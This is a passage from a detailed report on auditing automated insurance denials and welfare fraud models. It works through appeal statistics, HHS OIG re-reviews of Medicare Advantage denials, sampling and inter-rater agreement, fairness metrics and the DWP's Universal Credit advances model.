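| **The groups** | Named groups, including those that rarely appeal, and a plan for missing data | The deployer excludes a group that has complained, or cites missing data without trying to obtain any |
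| **The period** | Dates before and after each major change to the system | The audit covers only current practice, or starts just after the deployer replaced a faulty version |
| **Changes to the scope** | A named person outside the deployer who must approve each change, and a public record of the reasons | The deployer can narrow the scope after seeing early results |

An audit can easily define the path too narrowly when a human makes the final decision. Stanford HAI warns that AI tools that assemble and summarise the evidence can give a medical reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. An auditor who reads only the summary may agree with the denial for the same reason. The scope should therefore include the original file as well as the version the reviewer saw.

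Auditors using this checklist for UnitedHealthcare's post-acute care might ask what share of the denials from 2020 to 2022 were wrong under Medicare's rules, whether the false denial rate differed by age or disability, and how both figures changed after the insurer introduced each automated tool. They would need a re-review of the denials to answer these questions.

An audit's scope may be narrow for an honest reason, such as a small budget or a tool the deployer has just introduced. The auditor should ask for the reason in writing and publish it with the results. The contract should also let the auditor widen the scope when the evidence justifies it. For example, if 12 of the first 15 wrong denials come from one team of reviewers, the auditor needs the authority and the money to examine more of that team's work.

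## Establishing which denials were wrong

Before an auditor can count false denials, someone has to decide which denials were wrong. The easiest method is to treat the deployer's own final decisions as correct, because they are already in its records. DWP does this when it counts every staff refusal as a correct referral by its model.

This choice can decide the result of the audit. The invented insurer described earlier issued 120 denials, of which 45 were wrong. Ten people appealed and 8 of them won. An auditor who trusts the final decisions finds those 8 errors, records the other 37 as correct, and measures an error share of 6.7% instead of 37.5%. If only five people had appealed and four had won, the measured share would be 3.3%, although the insurer would have decided no better. A deployer could therefore improve its audit results by making appeals harder.

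### What appeals can prove

The dispute over nH Predict shows how little appeal figures alone can establish. The tool compares a patient leaving hospital with records of six million others and predicts how long the patient will need care. *Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed for the estates of two patients whose care UnitedHealthcare had stopped covering, alleges that the company knew the tool had a "90% error rate". It bases this figure on an allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but it also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. In a statement reported by Brown (2023), UnitedHealthcare denied using the tool to make coverage decisions.

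Suppose both figures are right and the insurer issued 100,000 denials. Patients appealed 200 of them, winning 180 appeals and losing 20. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, so the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 (0.18%), if all of those were correct, to 99,980 (99.98%), if all of them were wrong.

The same calculation works for any deployer that reports how many people appeal and how many win. If *a* is the share of denials appealed and *v* the share of those appeals that succeed, then:

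- Lowest possible error share = a × v
- Highest possible error share = a × v + (1 − a)

The two limits differ by 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A very high or very low success rate moves both limits but doesn't narrow the gap between them.

National figures are better than those in the complaint, but they still leave a wide range for the share of denials that were wrong. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives separate figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay.

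| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Lowest error share | Highest error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **nH Predict, as alleged** | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| **All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024** | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| **Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024** | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| **Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024** | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| **Long-term care hospitals, June 2024** | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

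An auditor can't use newer figures this way. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of appealed denials. The insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so *a* is unknown. An insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. CMS proposed in 2026 to make insurers publish the counts as well.

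### Why appeals are a biased sample

The limits in the table treat every denial overturned on appeal as wrong and every denial upheld on appeal as correct, but an appeal's outcome may not show whether the denial was right. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer hears the first appeal, and if it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A reversal by that reviewer hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score, so, as KFF points out, an insurer may overturn a denial it still thinks was right. This may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025, while insurers in the HealthCare.gov marketplace, which has no automatic outside review, overturned 43%.

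Failed appeals are no more reliable. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found in *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* that some insurers overturned 14% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and others up to 86%. The insurers with low rates may have made better initial decisions or been more reluctant to admit mistakes.

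The people who appeal also differ from those who don't. Someone with a strong case, an expensive treatment or a persistent doctor has more reason to appeal, which would make wrong denials more common among appealed denials than among the rest. But a very sick patient with no family may have an equally strong case and never appeal. In 2024 the share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health, so comparing insurers' overturn rates means comparing very different portions of their denials.

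The overall share of wrong denials depends more on how many unappealed denials were wrong than on the outcomes of appeals. If 5% of the unappealed denials in 2024 were wrong, about 14% of all denials were wrong. If half of the unappealed denials were wrong, the overall share was about 54%.

A "90% error rate" doesn't follow from the nH Predict figures, even if they are accurate. The complaint alleges the reversals "upon information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe the claim but don't claim to know it first-hand. Its wording also applies the 90% to denials in general, which can't be right if only 0.2% of people appeal. *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats both numbers and adds that appeals reverse more than 80% of prior authorization denials, but that figure still doesn't cover the denials that nobody appealed.

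The claim that almost nobody appeals is even weaker. The complaint took its 0.2% from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers refused claims in the HealthCare.gov marketplace, not Medicare Advantage. Skilled nursing patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials in June 2024. That figure covers requests to enter a facility, but many of the disputed nH Predict decisions ended care that had already begun, so neither figure matches them exactly.

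A low appeal rate could also mean either that patients feel helpless, as a critic might argue, or that they accept the insurer's decisions, as the insurer might. An auditor can find out which is true only by checking some of the denials that nobody appealed.

### The inspector general's re-review

The best-known check of this kind in American health insurance is HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It examined 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which together covered nearly 80% of members. OIG asked each insurer for a list of all its denials from 1 to 7 June 2019, then drew a random sample of 250 denied requests for treatment and 250 denied payments. After OIG removed cases that didn't belong, such as duplicate bills, 247 requests and 183 payments remained.

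Specialists in Medicare's coverage and billing rules read every file. They could settle 268 cases without a medical opinion, for example when a bill had arrived after the deadline. A doctor from a suitable specialty read the other 162. If the doctor thought the patient needed the treatment, or was unsure, three doctors discussed the case and had to agree. A rules specialist then checked whether Medicare would have covered the treatment.

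| Denials that met the rules | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests for treatment** | 13.3% | 8.9% to 19.3% |
| **Of all refused requests, wrong and reversed within three months** | 2.8% | 1.4% to 5.7% |
| **Payments after treatment** | 18.1% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| **Of all refused payments, wrong and reversed within three months** | 6.3% | 3.0% to 12.9% |

If every week of 2019 had been like that one, the 15 insurers would have wrongly refused about 85,000 requests for treatment that year.

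The insurers had reversed only about a fifth of the wrongly refused requests within three months (2.8 ÷ 13.3). In the sample, they reversed every such denial that was appealed, so the rest stood mainly because nobody appealed them. That fifth is an estimate of *p*, the chance that someone gets a false denial overturned. With *p* at 21%, an insurer that keeps the full $2,000 from a false denial can expect to gain about $1,580, and a penalty of about $7,500 would cancel that gain. The earlier illustration, which used appeal figures for all denials, put the penalty at about $18,800.

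The study also showed how one sampled case can expose many others. An insurer had refused to pay $108 for physical therapy because its software picked the wrong tax number for the provider. The insurer noticed the error only when the inspector general asked for the file, and then found that the same error might have affected 163 more payments.

AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, called the report misleading. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) describes AHIP's argument that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. That figure is compatible with the report. If insurers refuse 5% of requests and 13% of those refusals are wrong, they wrongly refuse about 7 requests in every 1,000.

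The method probably made the estimate somewhat low. If a single doctor decided that a patient didn't need the treatment, the denial counted as correct. The panel normally met only if that doctor disagreed with the insurer or was unsure, so second opinions could clear the insurer more easily than find against it. The rules specialists also read the insurer's reasons for refusing, which may have influenced them. On the other hand, some of the denials counted as wrong followed the insurers' own medical criteria, which Medicare might have allowed.

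The study was not designed to test AI tools or compare groups of patients, and its data are more than seven years old. The inspector general returned to the subject in June 2026 with HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which used appeals instead of rereading files and covers requests to enter skilled nursing facilities. The 19 insurers in the 2026 study had about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026), a summary by an association of long-term care clinicians.

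The contractor naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, handled half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, while insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11%. When naviHealth's denials were appealed, insurers overturned 97% of them. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These rates are a strong reason to reread the unappealed denials, though they don't show whether nH Predict influenced any of them.

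### How to run a re-review

An auditor can improve on the 2022 study in a few ways. A sound procedure would be:

1. Someone independent of the deployer draws a random sample from all denials in the period, whether or not anyone appealed.
2. The auditor mixes in some approved claims and removes the original decision, the model's score and any record of an appeal from every file.
3. Two qualified reviewers decide each claim separately, using written criteria that the auditor fixed in advance.
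4. A third reviewer or a panel settles the disagreements, including those where the first two leaned towards the deployer.
5. The auditor publishes the error share, its margin of error, how often the reviewers agreed, and how many cases they couldn't decide.

The approved claims keep reviewers from assuming that the deployer denied every claim they see. They also provide a rough count of false approvals and help identify any reviewer who would approve almost anything. Hiding the deployer's decision also hides its reason, which reviewers sometimes need to judge whether it applied a rule correctly. They can record their own decision first, then read the reason and note whether it changed their minds.

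Agreement between reviewers needs careful reading because most denials may be easy to judge. Suppose two doctors each reread 400 denials:

| | Second doctor: wrong | Second doctor: correct |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor: wrong** | 32 | 20 |
| **First doctor: correct** | 20 | 328 |

They agree on 360 of the 400, or 90%, and each finds that 13% of the denials were wrong. But two doctors who picked 13% of the files at random would agree 77% of the time (0.13² + 0.87²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

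Kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.774) ÷ (1 − 0.774) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.56 is only moderate. With this much disagreement, the error share depends on how many doctors must call a denial wrong. In the table, it is 8% if both must and 18% if one is enough. An auditor who chooses between these rules after seeing the results can more than double the deployer's error share or cut it by more than half.

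### How many denials to reread

For a simple random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about:

Margin = 1.96 × √(share wrong × share correct ÷ sample size)

If reviewers find 52 wrong denials in a sample of 400, the estimated share of wrong denials is 13%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 400), or 3.3 percentage points. The true figure is probably between 9.7% and 16.3%. A sample of 400 gives nearly the same precision for an insurer with 50,000 denials as for one with four million.

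Halving the margin of error takes four times as many files, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. At $150 per review and two reviewers per file, reviewing 400 denials costs $120,000 and reviewing 1,600 costs $480,000. The smaller sample is usually enough to tell whether a deployer has a serious problem.

How an auditor draws the sample also affects the margin of error. The inspector general took relatively few files from the insurers with the most denials, to avoid overburdening them. Each refused request sampled from the two largest insurers therefore represented about 104 denials, while each one from the nine smallest represented about 21. The estimate depended heavily on a few files, which helps explain why its confidence interval was wider than the formula gives for 247 cases.

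The margin of error covers only the chance variation from sampling, and a bigger sample won't correct reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 400 sampled denials were wrong. If the reviewers identify 32 of them but also judge 18 of the 360 correct denials to be wrong, they report 50 errors, or 12.5%, when the true share is 10%. To estimate such mistakes, the auditor can have a senior panel review a random part of the sample again, including cases on which the first two reviewers agreed.

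### Incomplete files, vague rules and new evidence

Some denials are hard to classify as wrong or correct, such as those an insurer issues because it says the file lacks a document. Virtix gives this reason for most of its refusals in WISeR. The auditor should first check whether the document was really missing and whether the rules required it. In one case from the 2022 study, an insurer refused a $3,674 request for Botox to treat incontinence, saying it had no record of the patient's earlier use of the drug. The record was already in the file, so the denial was wrong.

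If a necessary document was missing, the denial was correct. An auditor should still count these cases separately because they need a different remedy, such as a clearer form or a phone call to the doctor. A deployer can hide a burdensome process by counting them as ordinary correct denials, and a critic who counts them as false denials will overstate how often the deployer misapplied its rules.

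Some files may also contain too little information for reviewers to decide whether the denial was wrong. The auditor can then report a range. If reviewers find that 52 of 400 denials were wrong and cannot decide on another 40, the error share is between 13% and 23%. Dropping the 40 cases would give a single figure of 14.4%, which looks more precise but assumes that the undecided denials were wrong as often as the decided ones.

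Vague rules can also make it hard to tell whether a denial was wrong. In the 2022 study, an insurer refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. Medicare's rule says there is no general requirement to try other tests before a CT scan. But officials at CMS told the inspector general that insurers could add criteria based on medical evidence, as long as these didn't "contradict" Medicare's. The inspector general concluded that the scan met Medicare's coverage rules but couldn't tell whether CMS would have allowed the denial.

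Since 2024, CMS has barred Medicare Advantage insurers from using prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare, though they can still apply their own criteria where Medicare's are incomplete. The same denial could therefore be defensible in 2019 and wrong in 2024, so reviewers need the rules that applied on the day of the decision. Where the rules are unclear, the auditor can publish two error shares, one under the deployer's reading and one under the reading most favourable to the claimant. If the shares are far apart, such as 6% and 19%, the regulator should probably clarify the rule before arguing about the software.

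A deployer may attribute a successful appeal to new evidence, as UnitedHealthcare did in Massachusetts. One cancer patient in the 2022 study waited five weeks for a CT scan that doctors needed to assess the disease. Her doctor sent more information and won the appeal, but the inspector general's panel found that the original request already contained enough.

Reviewers can decide each claim twice, first from the file as it stood on the day of the denial and then with everything that arrived later. If they would approve the claim on the original file, the denial was wrong. If they would approve it only with the later evidence, the denial was correct when the insurer made it, and the auditor should ask whether the insurer had told the doctor what was missing. Reviewers shouldn't see what happened to the patient afterwards, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless.

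### Checking people at random for fraud

Fraud scoring has an additional problem, because agencies usually investigate only the people a model flags. They learn nothing about the others, and the results can make a biased model look fair. Here are invented figures for two groups with the same amount of fraud:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimants** | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| **Actual fraud** | 2,000 (4%) | 2,000 (4%) |
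| **Flagged and investigated** | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| **Fraud found** | 400 | 100 |
| **Fraud missed** | 1,600 | 1,900 |

The model has sent 3,600 honest people in group A for investigation and only 900 in group B. It still seems to treat the groups equally, because investigators find fraud in 10% of the flagged cases in each. The agency's records also contain four times as many fraud cases from group A as from group B. If the agency trains its next model on those records, that model may flag group A even more often, and the extra investigations will produce more cases that seem to confirm the pattern.

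A random sample avoids this circularity. The agency picks, say, 1,000 people at random from each group, regardless of their scores, and investigates them all in the same way. It should find about 40 cases of fraud in each group, which would show that the groups commit fraud at about the same rate and that flagging one four times as often is unjustified. The sample also shows how much fraud the model misses. With 1,000 people per group, an estimate of 4% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so an agency looking for small differences needs a larger sample.

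Flagged cases should be compared with a random sample, and the investigators shouldn't know which cases are which, or they may search harder through the flagged ones. DWP met both conditions when it tested its model for benefit advances, because it compared flagged requests with a random sample and its staff don't see the scores.

Random checks bother honest people, since about 960 of the 1,000 people picked from each group will have done nothing wrong. An agency can reduce the harm by paying their claims as usual during the check and by checking no more people than necessary. But a model that flags honest people also causes them trouble, and without a random group the agency can't tell how much of that trouble is justified.

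Investigators can wrongly find fraud even in randomly selected cases. Suppose they do so in 2% of honest cases. Among 1,000 people picked at random, of whom 40 have committed fraud, they will report the 40 real cases and about 19 false ones, so nearly a third of their fraud findings will be wrong. Among 1,000 flagged people, of whom 100 have committed fraud, they will report the 100 real cases and 18 false ones, so about 15% will be wrong. These errors inflate the random group's fraud rate proportionally more than the flagged group's, which can make the model look less useful than it is. Independent reviewers should therefore reread a sample of the fraud findings from both groups, without knowing which group each case came from.

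## Comparing errors between groups

Once reviewers have decided which denials were wrong, the auditor can sort the results by age, sex, race or disability to see which groups the errors affect most. The arithmetic is easy, but the auditor also has to choose what to measure, which groups to compare, how big a gap counts as a problem and how many cases to read. A deployer that makes those choices after seeing the data can often find a defensible combination that shows no problem.

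### Two measures that disagree

Suppose an agency's fraud model scores two groups of 1,000 claimants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheats** | 80 | 160 |
| **People flagged** | 100 | 200 |
| **Cheats flagged** | 60 | 120 |
| **Honest people flagged** | 40 | 80 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | 60% | 60% |
| **Share of cheats caught** | 75% | 75% |
| **Share of honest people flagged** | 4.3% | 9.5% |

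The deployer would compare the groups by the share of flags that are correct. That share is 60% in both groups, so investigators have equal reason to act on a flag from either. The model also catches cheats equally well in both. An honest claimant in group B would instead compare the share of honest people flagged, because the model flags honest people in group B for investigation at more than twice the rate it does in group A.

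Both can defend their choice, and a better model would not necessarily settle the argument, because the three percentages depend on one another:

Share of honest people flagged = (cheats ÷ honest people) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × share of cheats caught

The share of honest people wrongly flagged is 80/920 × 40/60 × 0.75, or 4.3%, in group A and 160/840 × 80/120 × 0.75, or 9.5%, in group B. If flags are equally reliable in both groups and the model catches the same share of cheats in each, honest people in the group with more fraud must be flagged more often, unless the model makes no wrong flags. The agency could set a higher cutoff for group B, but it would then catch a smaller share of that group's cheats, and separate cutoffs by race or sex may be unlawful. ProPublica found that the reoffending score wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. The developer made the same defence,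 replying that a high score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants.

The weight each measure deserves depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a quick check that the claimant never notices, the deployer's measure is reasonable. If it stops someone's payments, the share of honest people flagged matters more. For denials, the equivalent is the false denial rate. An auditor comparing groups should normally put this rate first, because the share of denials that are wrong also depends on the number of invalid claims in each group.

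The deployer's defence also depends on group B really having 160 cheats. Suppose staff were wrong in 20 of the 120 flagged cases where they found fraud. Then only half the flags in group B were correct, the model flagged 100 of 860 honest people (11.6%), and the apparent equality between the groups came from the agency's own mistakes.

Even after choosing a measure, a deployer can make a gap look small by comparing the shares of people who escaped harm. The model did not flag 95.7% of honest people in group A and 90.5% in group B. The ratio of these shares is 0.95, well above the 0.8 needed to pass the four-fifths test that New York City's employers often cite. But the model did flag 4.3% of honest people in group A and 9.5% in group B, which is 2.2 times the share in group A.

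### How the British analyses became public

DWP has tested its model for Universal Credit advances several times. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, trace these tests through 51 freedom of information requests about the department's fraud tools, seven of which DWP answered fully. An analysis before the launch found "some evidence of bias toward older claimants". The official explanation was that fraudsters tend to say they are over 25, because older claimants can receive more.

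For years the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published its conclusions without the figures. Its annual report said a fairness analysis had raised no immediate concerns but left out the results, an omission criticised in Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* reports that released documents showed repeated assessments since at least July 2023.

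The February 2024 analysis was the first post-launch analysis to become public. According to Currie and Spring, someone had requested it along with DWP's AI strategy and other papers. DWP withheld the other documents, saying it planned to publish them later, but released a redacted copy of the analysis, which the Guardian reported on that December. The disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality appeared both in whom the model flagged and in how often staff then refused those people's requests. The analysis did not cover race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. Computer Weekly reported that DWP had no immediate concerns about those either, because its safeguards apply to everyone.

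The redactions hid which age groups and nationalities fared worse, and whether the model flagged disabled people more or less often than others. Officials said they wanted to stop fraudsters from gaming the system. Later that December a minister refused, for a similar reason, to publish the equality assessment made before the launch (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2024).

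Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, repeatedly asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) about bias in its automated systems. DWP then promised to publish its analyses, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The department briefed the committee's members privately in June 2025 and published detailed results a month later.

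### What DWP found and how it judged the results

The 2025 assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. DWP calculated how often the model flagged each group, and how often staff refused the flagged requests, as a ratio to a comparison group:

| Group | Compared with | How often flagged | How often staff refused a flagged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aged 16–24** | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
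| **Aged 25–34** | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| **Aged 45–54** | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| **Aged 55–65** | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| **Aged 66 or over** | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| **Non-UK nationals** | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| **Couples** | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| **People reporting an illness** | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the ratio of 0.97 for non-UK nationals. DWP advises caution about the result for people aged 66 or over, who made up only 0.1% of the data and can claim only in unusual circumstances. If the model scored about a million people, as Big Brother Watch reports, this group still included roughly a thousand people, too many for chance to explain a ratio of 49.

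Staff refused flagged requests from claimants aged 45 and over less often than other flagged requests. This also undermines the old explanation for the bias, that the model flagged older claimants because fraudsters pretend to be older. If that were the reason, staff should have refused those requests at least as often as the others.

DWP calls an outcome "good" when the two ratios are consistent, and in practice it checked whether both were above 1 or both below. This test can mislead in either direction. Like group B in the invented example, non-UK nationals had about twice as many flags, which were upheld about equally often. DWP treated this as a reason to retrain the model, though a deployer could call it fair. Couples passed because both their ratios were below 1, although staff upheld their flags only about a quarter as often as single people's.

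If the model flags 100 of 1,000 single claimants and staff refuse 30 of those, DWP's ratios imply 83 flags and about 6 refusals per 1,000 couples. About 77 couples would then go through a check that ends in approval, compared with 70 single claimants, even though the model flags couples less often. Whether this happened depends on the actual refusal rate, which the published tables don't give because they contain only ratios. The result for people aged 55 to 65 doesn't depend on that rate. Staff refused their flagged requests less often than those of people aged 35 to 44, so checks that ended in approval must have been more than 2.8 times as common in the older group.

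DWP gave four reasons for finding "minimal concerns" and keeping the model in use: a person always makes the decision, some of the disparities were consistent, approved claimants were barely delayed, and the model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection.

Staff make the final decisions, so the model can't refuse anyone by itself, but the checks can still fall unevenly. The median delay of one day leaves out the people whom staff wrongly refused, and it gives little information about the slowest cases, which matter to someone who needs the advance for rent. DWP also needs to describe its comparison with random selection more clearly. It says that it combined random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the comparison sample was high-risk, the model could be at most twice as good as the sample, even if staff found no fraud among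 the low-risk half. DWP may have reweighted the results or sampled both kinds of request at the same rate, and either would make its figure of 2.9 possible.

### The National Audit Office and the events of 2026

In *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the National Audit Office welcomed the greater openness and encouraged DWP to keep testing new technology. It also said that the model sent too many people aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals for review, and that those people had to find and supply extra evidence. It noted that DWP had tested only one of the nine protected characteristics, age, which is also the only one the model uses as an input. Staff decisions feed back into the model, so DWP has to repeat the test as the model changes.

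According to DWP's transparency record, the department retrains the model if a fairness assessment finds disparities. In April 2026, Trendall reported that the promised retraining and an assessment of the model's effectiveness were still to come. On 3 September, the Public Accounts Committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which concerns the effectiveness assessment.

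In August the Independent Monitoring Authority closed its inquiry into nationality with no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It was satisfied that the model put EU citizens and others it protects at no greater risk of disadvantage. Some of the evidence was classified, so outsiders can't check how the authority reconciled this finding with the ratio of 2.27. That ratio covers all non-UK nationals, and EU citizens may have fared better than the rest.

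The unresolved questions about method could soon affect people already receiving benefits, through the claim-review model that IBTimes UK reported on in November.

### Comparison groups and thresholds

DWP compared each age group with people aged 35 to 44 because they made the most requests, which gives steadier estimates. Government guidance recommends this and treats a ratio as "notable" only if it falls outside 0.80 to 1.25, a version of the four-fifths rule.

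Changing the comparison group can change which ratios are notable. People aged 45 to 54 had a notable ratio for flags (1.35) and an acceptable one for refusals (0.86) when compared with people aged 35 to 44. Their ratios are 1.35 ÷ 1.13 = 1.19 for flags and 0.86 ÷ 1.22 = 0.70 for refusals when compared with people aged 25 to 34, so the flags look acceptable and the refusals notable. An auditor can avoid this problem by publishing the rate and the number of cases for every group, so that readers can make their own comparisons.

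Broad groups can also hide a disparity. Suppose a model flags 4% of honest claimants from each of nine foreign nationalities and 20% from a tenth, and all ten groups are the same size. The average for foreign claimants is 5.6%. If the model flags 4.5% of honest nationals, the ratio of the foreign rate to the national rate is 1.24, just inside the acceptable range. Yet honest claimants of the tenth nationality are flagged at more than four times the rate for nationals.

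Deployers often ask the auditor to adjust for differences between groups by comparing only similar cases. This is sensible if older patients are denied more often only because they request treatments that are harder to document. But comparing only people with the same risk score hides any bias that the score itself introduced. Comparing only people with the same record of past investigations also hides bias if the agency investigated one group more often. Publishing the gap with and without the adjustment shows how much the adjustment changes it.

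A ratio alone is also a poor guide to harm. If 40% of one group's denials are wrong and 49% of another's, the ratio is 1.23, which is not notable under DWP's rule, yet the second group has 90 more wrong denials in every 1,000. A gap between 0.1% and 0.3% is notable under the same rule but amounts to only two more in every 1,000. So the auditor should also set a limit for the absolute gap.

The model flags claims that score above a threshold. It can treat two groups alike when it flags the riskiest 1% of claims and very differently when it flags 10%. The auditor should therefore test the threshold that was in use and any other that the deployer plans to adopt.

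The definition of an error can bias a comparison. DWP's Targeted Case Review programme, which checks existing Universal Credit claims, selects people with some protected characteristics more often than their share of claimants. The department defended this by saying that targeting finds errors more often, by about 12 percentage points. But the National Audit Office reported that the programme's reviewers found errors in 20% of cases in 2024–25, compared with 24% in a random sample for the annual fraud statistics. DWP replied that the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the programme looks for larger ones. DWP may be right, but the comparison can't justify selecting some groups more often until both figures use the same definition of an error.

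### When race or disability is missing

Universal Credit claimants can skip the questions about race, disability and other characteristics. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have answered, and too few of those flagged by the advances model had answered. The only suitable data it found in other sources was dates of birth. Its figures on couples and reported illness can't replace data on marriage and disability, because a couple may be unmarried and an illness may not meet the legal definition of disability.

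The department's caution has a statistical basis. Suppose a model flags 50 people in each of two ethnic groups of 1,000. In both groups, 760 of the 950 people it doesn't flag state their ethnicity, but 35 of the flagged people do so in one group and only 20 in the other. Among people who state their ethnicity, the flag rates are 4.4% and 2.6%, a large disparity, even though the true rate is 5% in both groups. A different pattern of missing answers could hide a real disparity.

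That justifies distrusting the incomplete data, but it offers little reassurance about the characteristics nobody tested. Trendall quotes a submission by Amnesty International, which argued that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". A model that tends to flag people who skip optional questions can also go untested under the rule, because flagging them can push the response rate among flagged people below 70%. DWP has withheld the section of its transparency record on how complete and representative the model's data are, citing the risk to fraud prevention.

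If data on claimants' race and disability are missing, an auditor could have an outside survey team ask a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants and pass on the answers without names. Persistent follow-up matters more than a large sample. Sometimes the data exist but are held elsewhere. An earlier National Audit Office review, reported by UKAuthority, found that DWP kept personal data separate on its analytical systems for security but planned to bring them in.

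Auditors in the United States often infer race from names and addresses when no one can ask people their race. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on the race of people who share a person's surname and adjusts them for where that person lives. Suppose 40% of people with a claimant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the claimant's neighbourhood. The estimated probability that the claimant is Black is then (0.4 × 4) ÷ (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or 73%.

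The method works fairly well for surnames that are common in one group and rare in others. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the method relies heavily on their addresses and tends to miss Black people in mostly white areas. It can also misclassify people who took a spouse's name or have parents of different races. It doesn't help identify who has a disability.

Errors in labeling people's race usually make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white claimants have valid claims, with false denial rates of 10% and 5%. If the method mislabels a fifth of each group at random, the measured rates are 9% and 6%, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.5. But the mistakes may not be random. If the Black claimants it mislabels live in richer areas and have a false denial rate of only 4%, the measured rates become 10.2% and 4.8%, which slightly exaggerates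 the gap.

An auditor can count the claimant in the surname example as 0.73 of a Black claimant instead of classifying the claimant as Black or not. This avoids some errors, but not those that depend on where people live. A better approach is to ask a few hundred people their race and measure how often the method is wrong for each group. The auditor should keep the inferred race to itself, since a deployer that stored it could use it in decisions.

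### How many denials per group

A small sample can hide a large disparity. The number of denials an auditor should reread in each group is about:

Denials per group = 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

Here *a* and *b* are the error shares in the two groups, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of one group's denials are wrong and 15% of the other's, the audit needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680, denials from each group.

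If reviewers check 100 denials per group and find 10 wrong in one group and 15 in the other, the gap is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9. The second group's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 4 points lower to 14 points higher than the first's. Even if the true rates were 10% and 15%, an audit of this size would miss the difference about four times in five. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence, because the auditor would probably report it whether or not the difference existed. With 100 denials per group, an audit can reliably detect only much larger differences, such as error rates of roughly 10% and 25%.

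A sample of 400 denials is usually enough to measure a deployer's overall error share, but it is too small to compare groups. Split evenly between two groups, it would detect a difference between error shares of 10% and 15% only a third of the time. If one group accounts for a tenth of all denials, a simple random sample of 400 will include only about 40 from that group, so the auditor should draw a separate sample from each group. At $150 a review and two reviewers per file, reviewing 680 denials from each of two groups would cost about $408,000, which gives a deployer a plausible excuse to settle for fewer.

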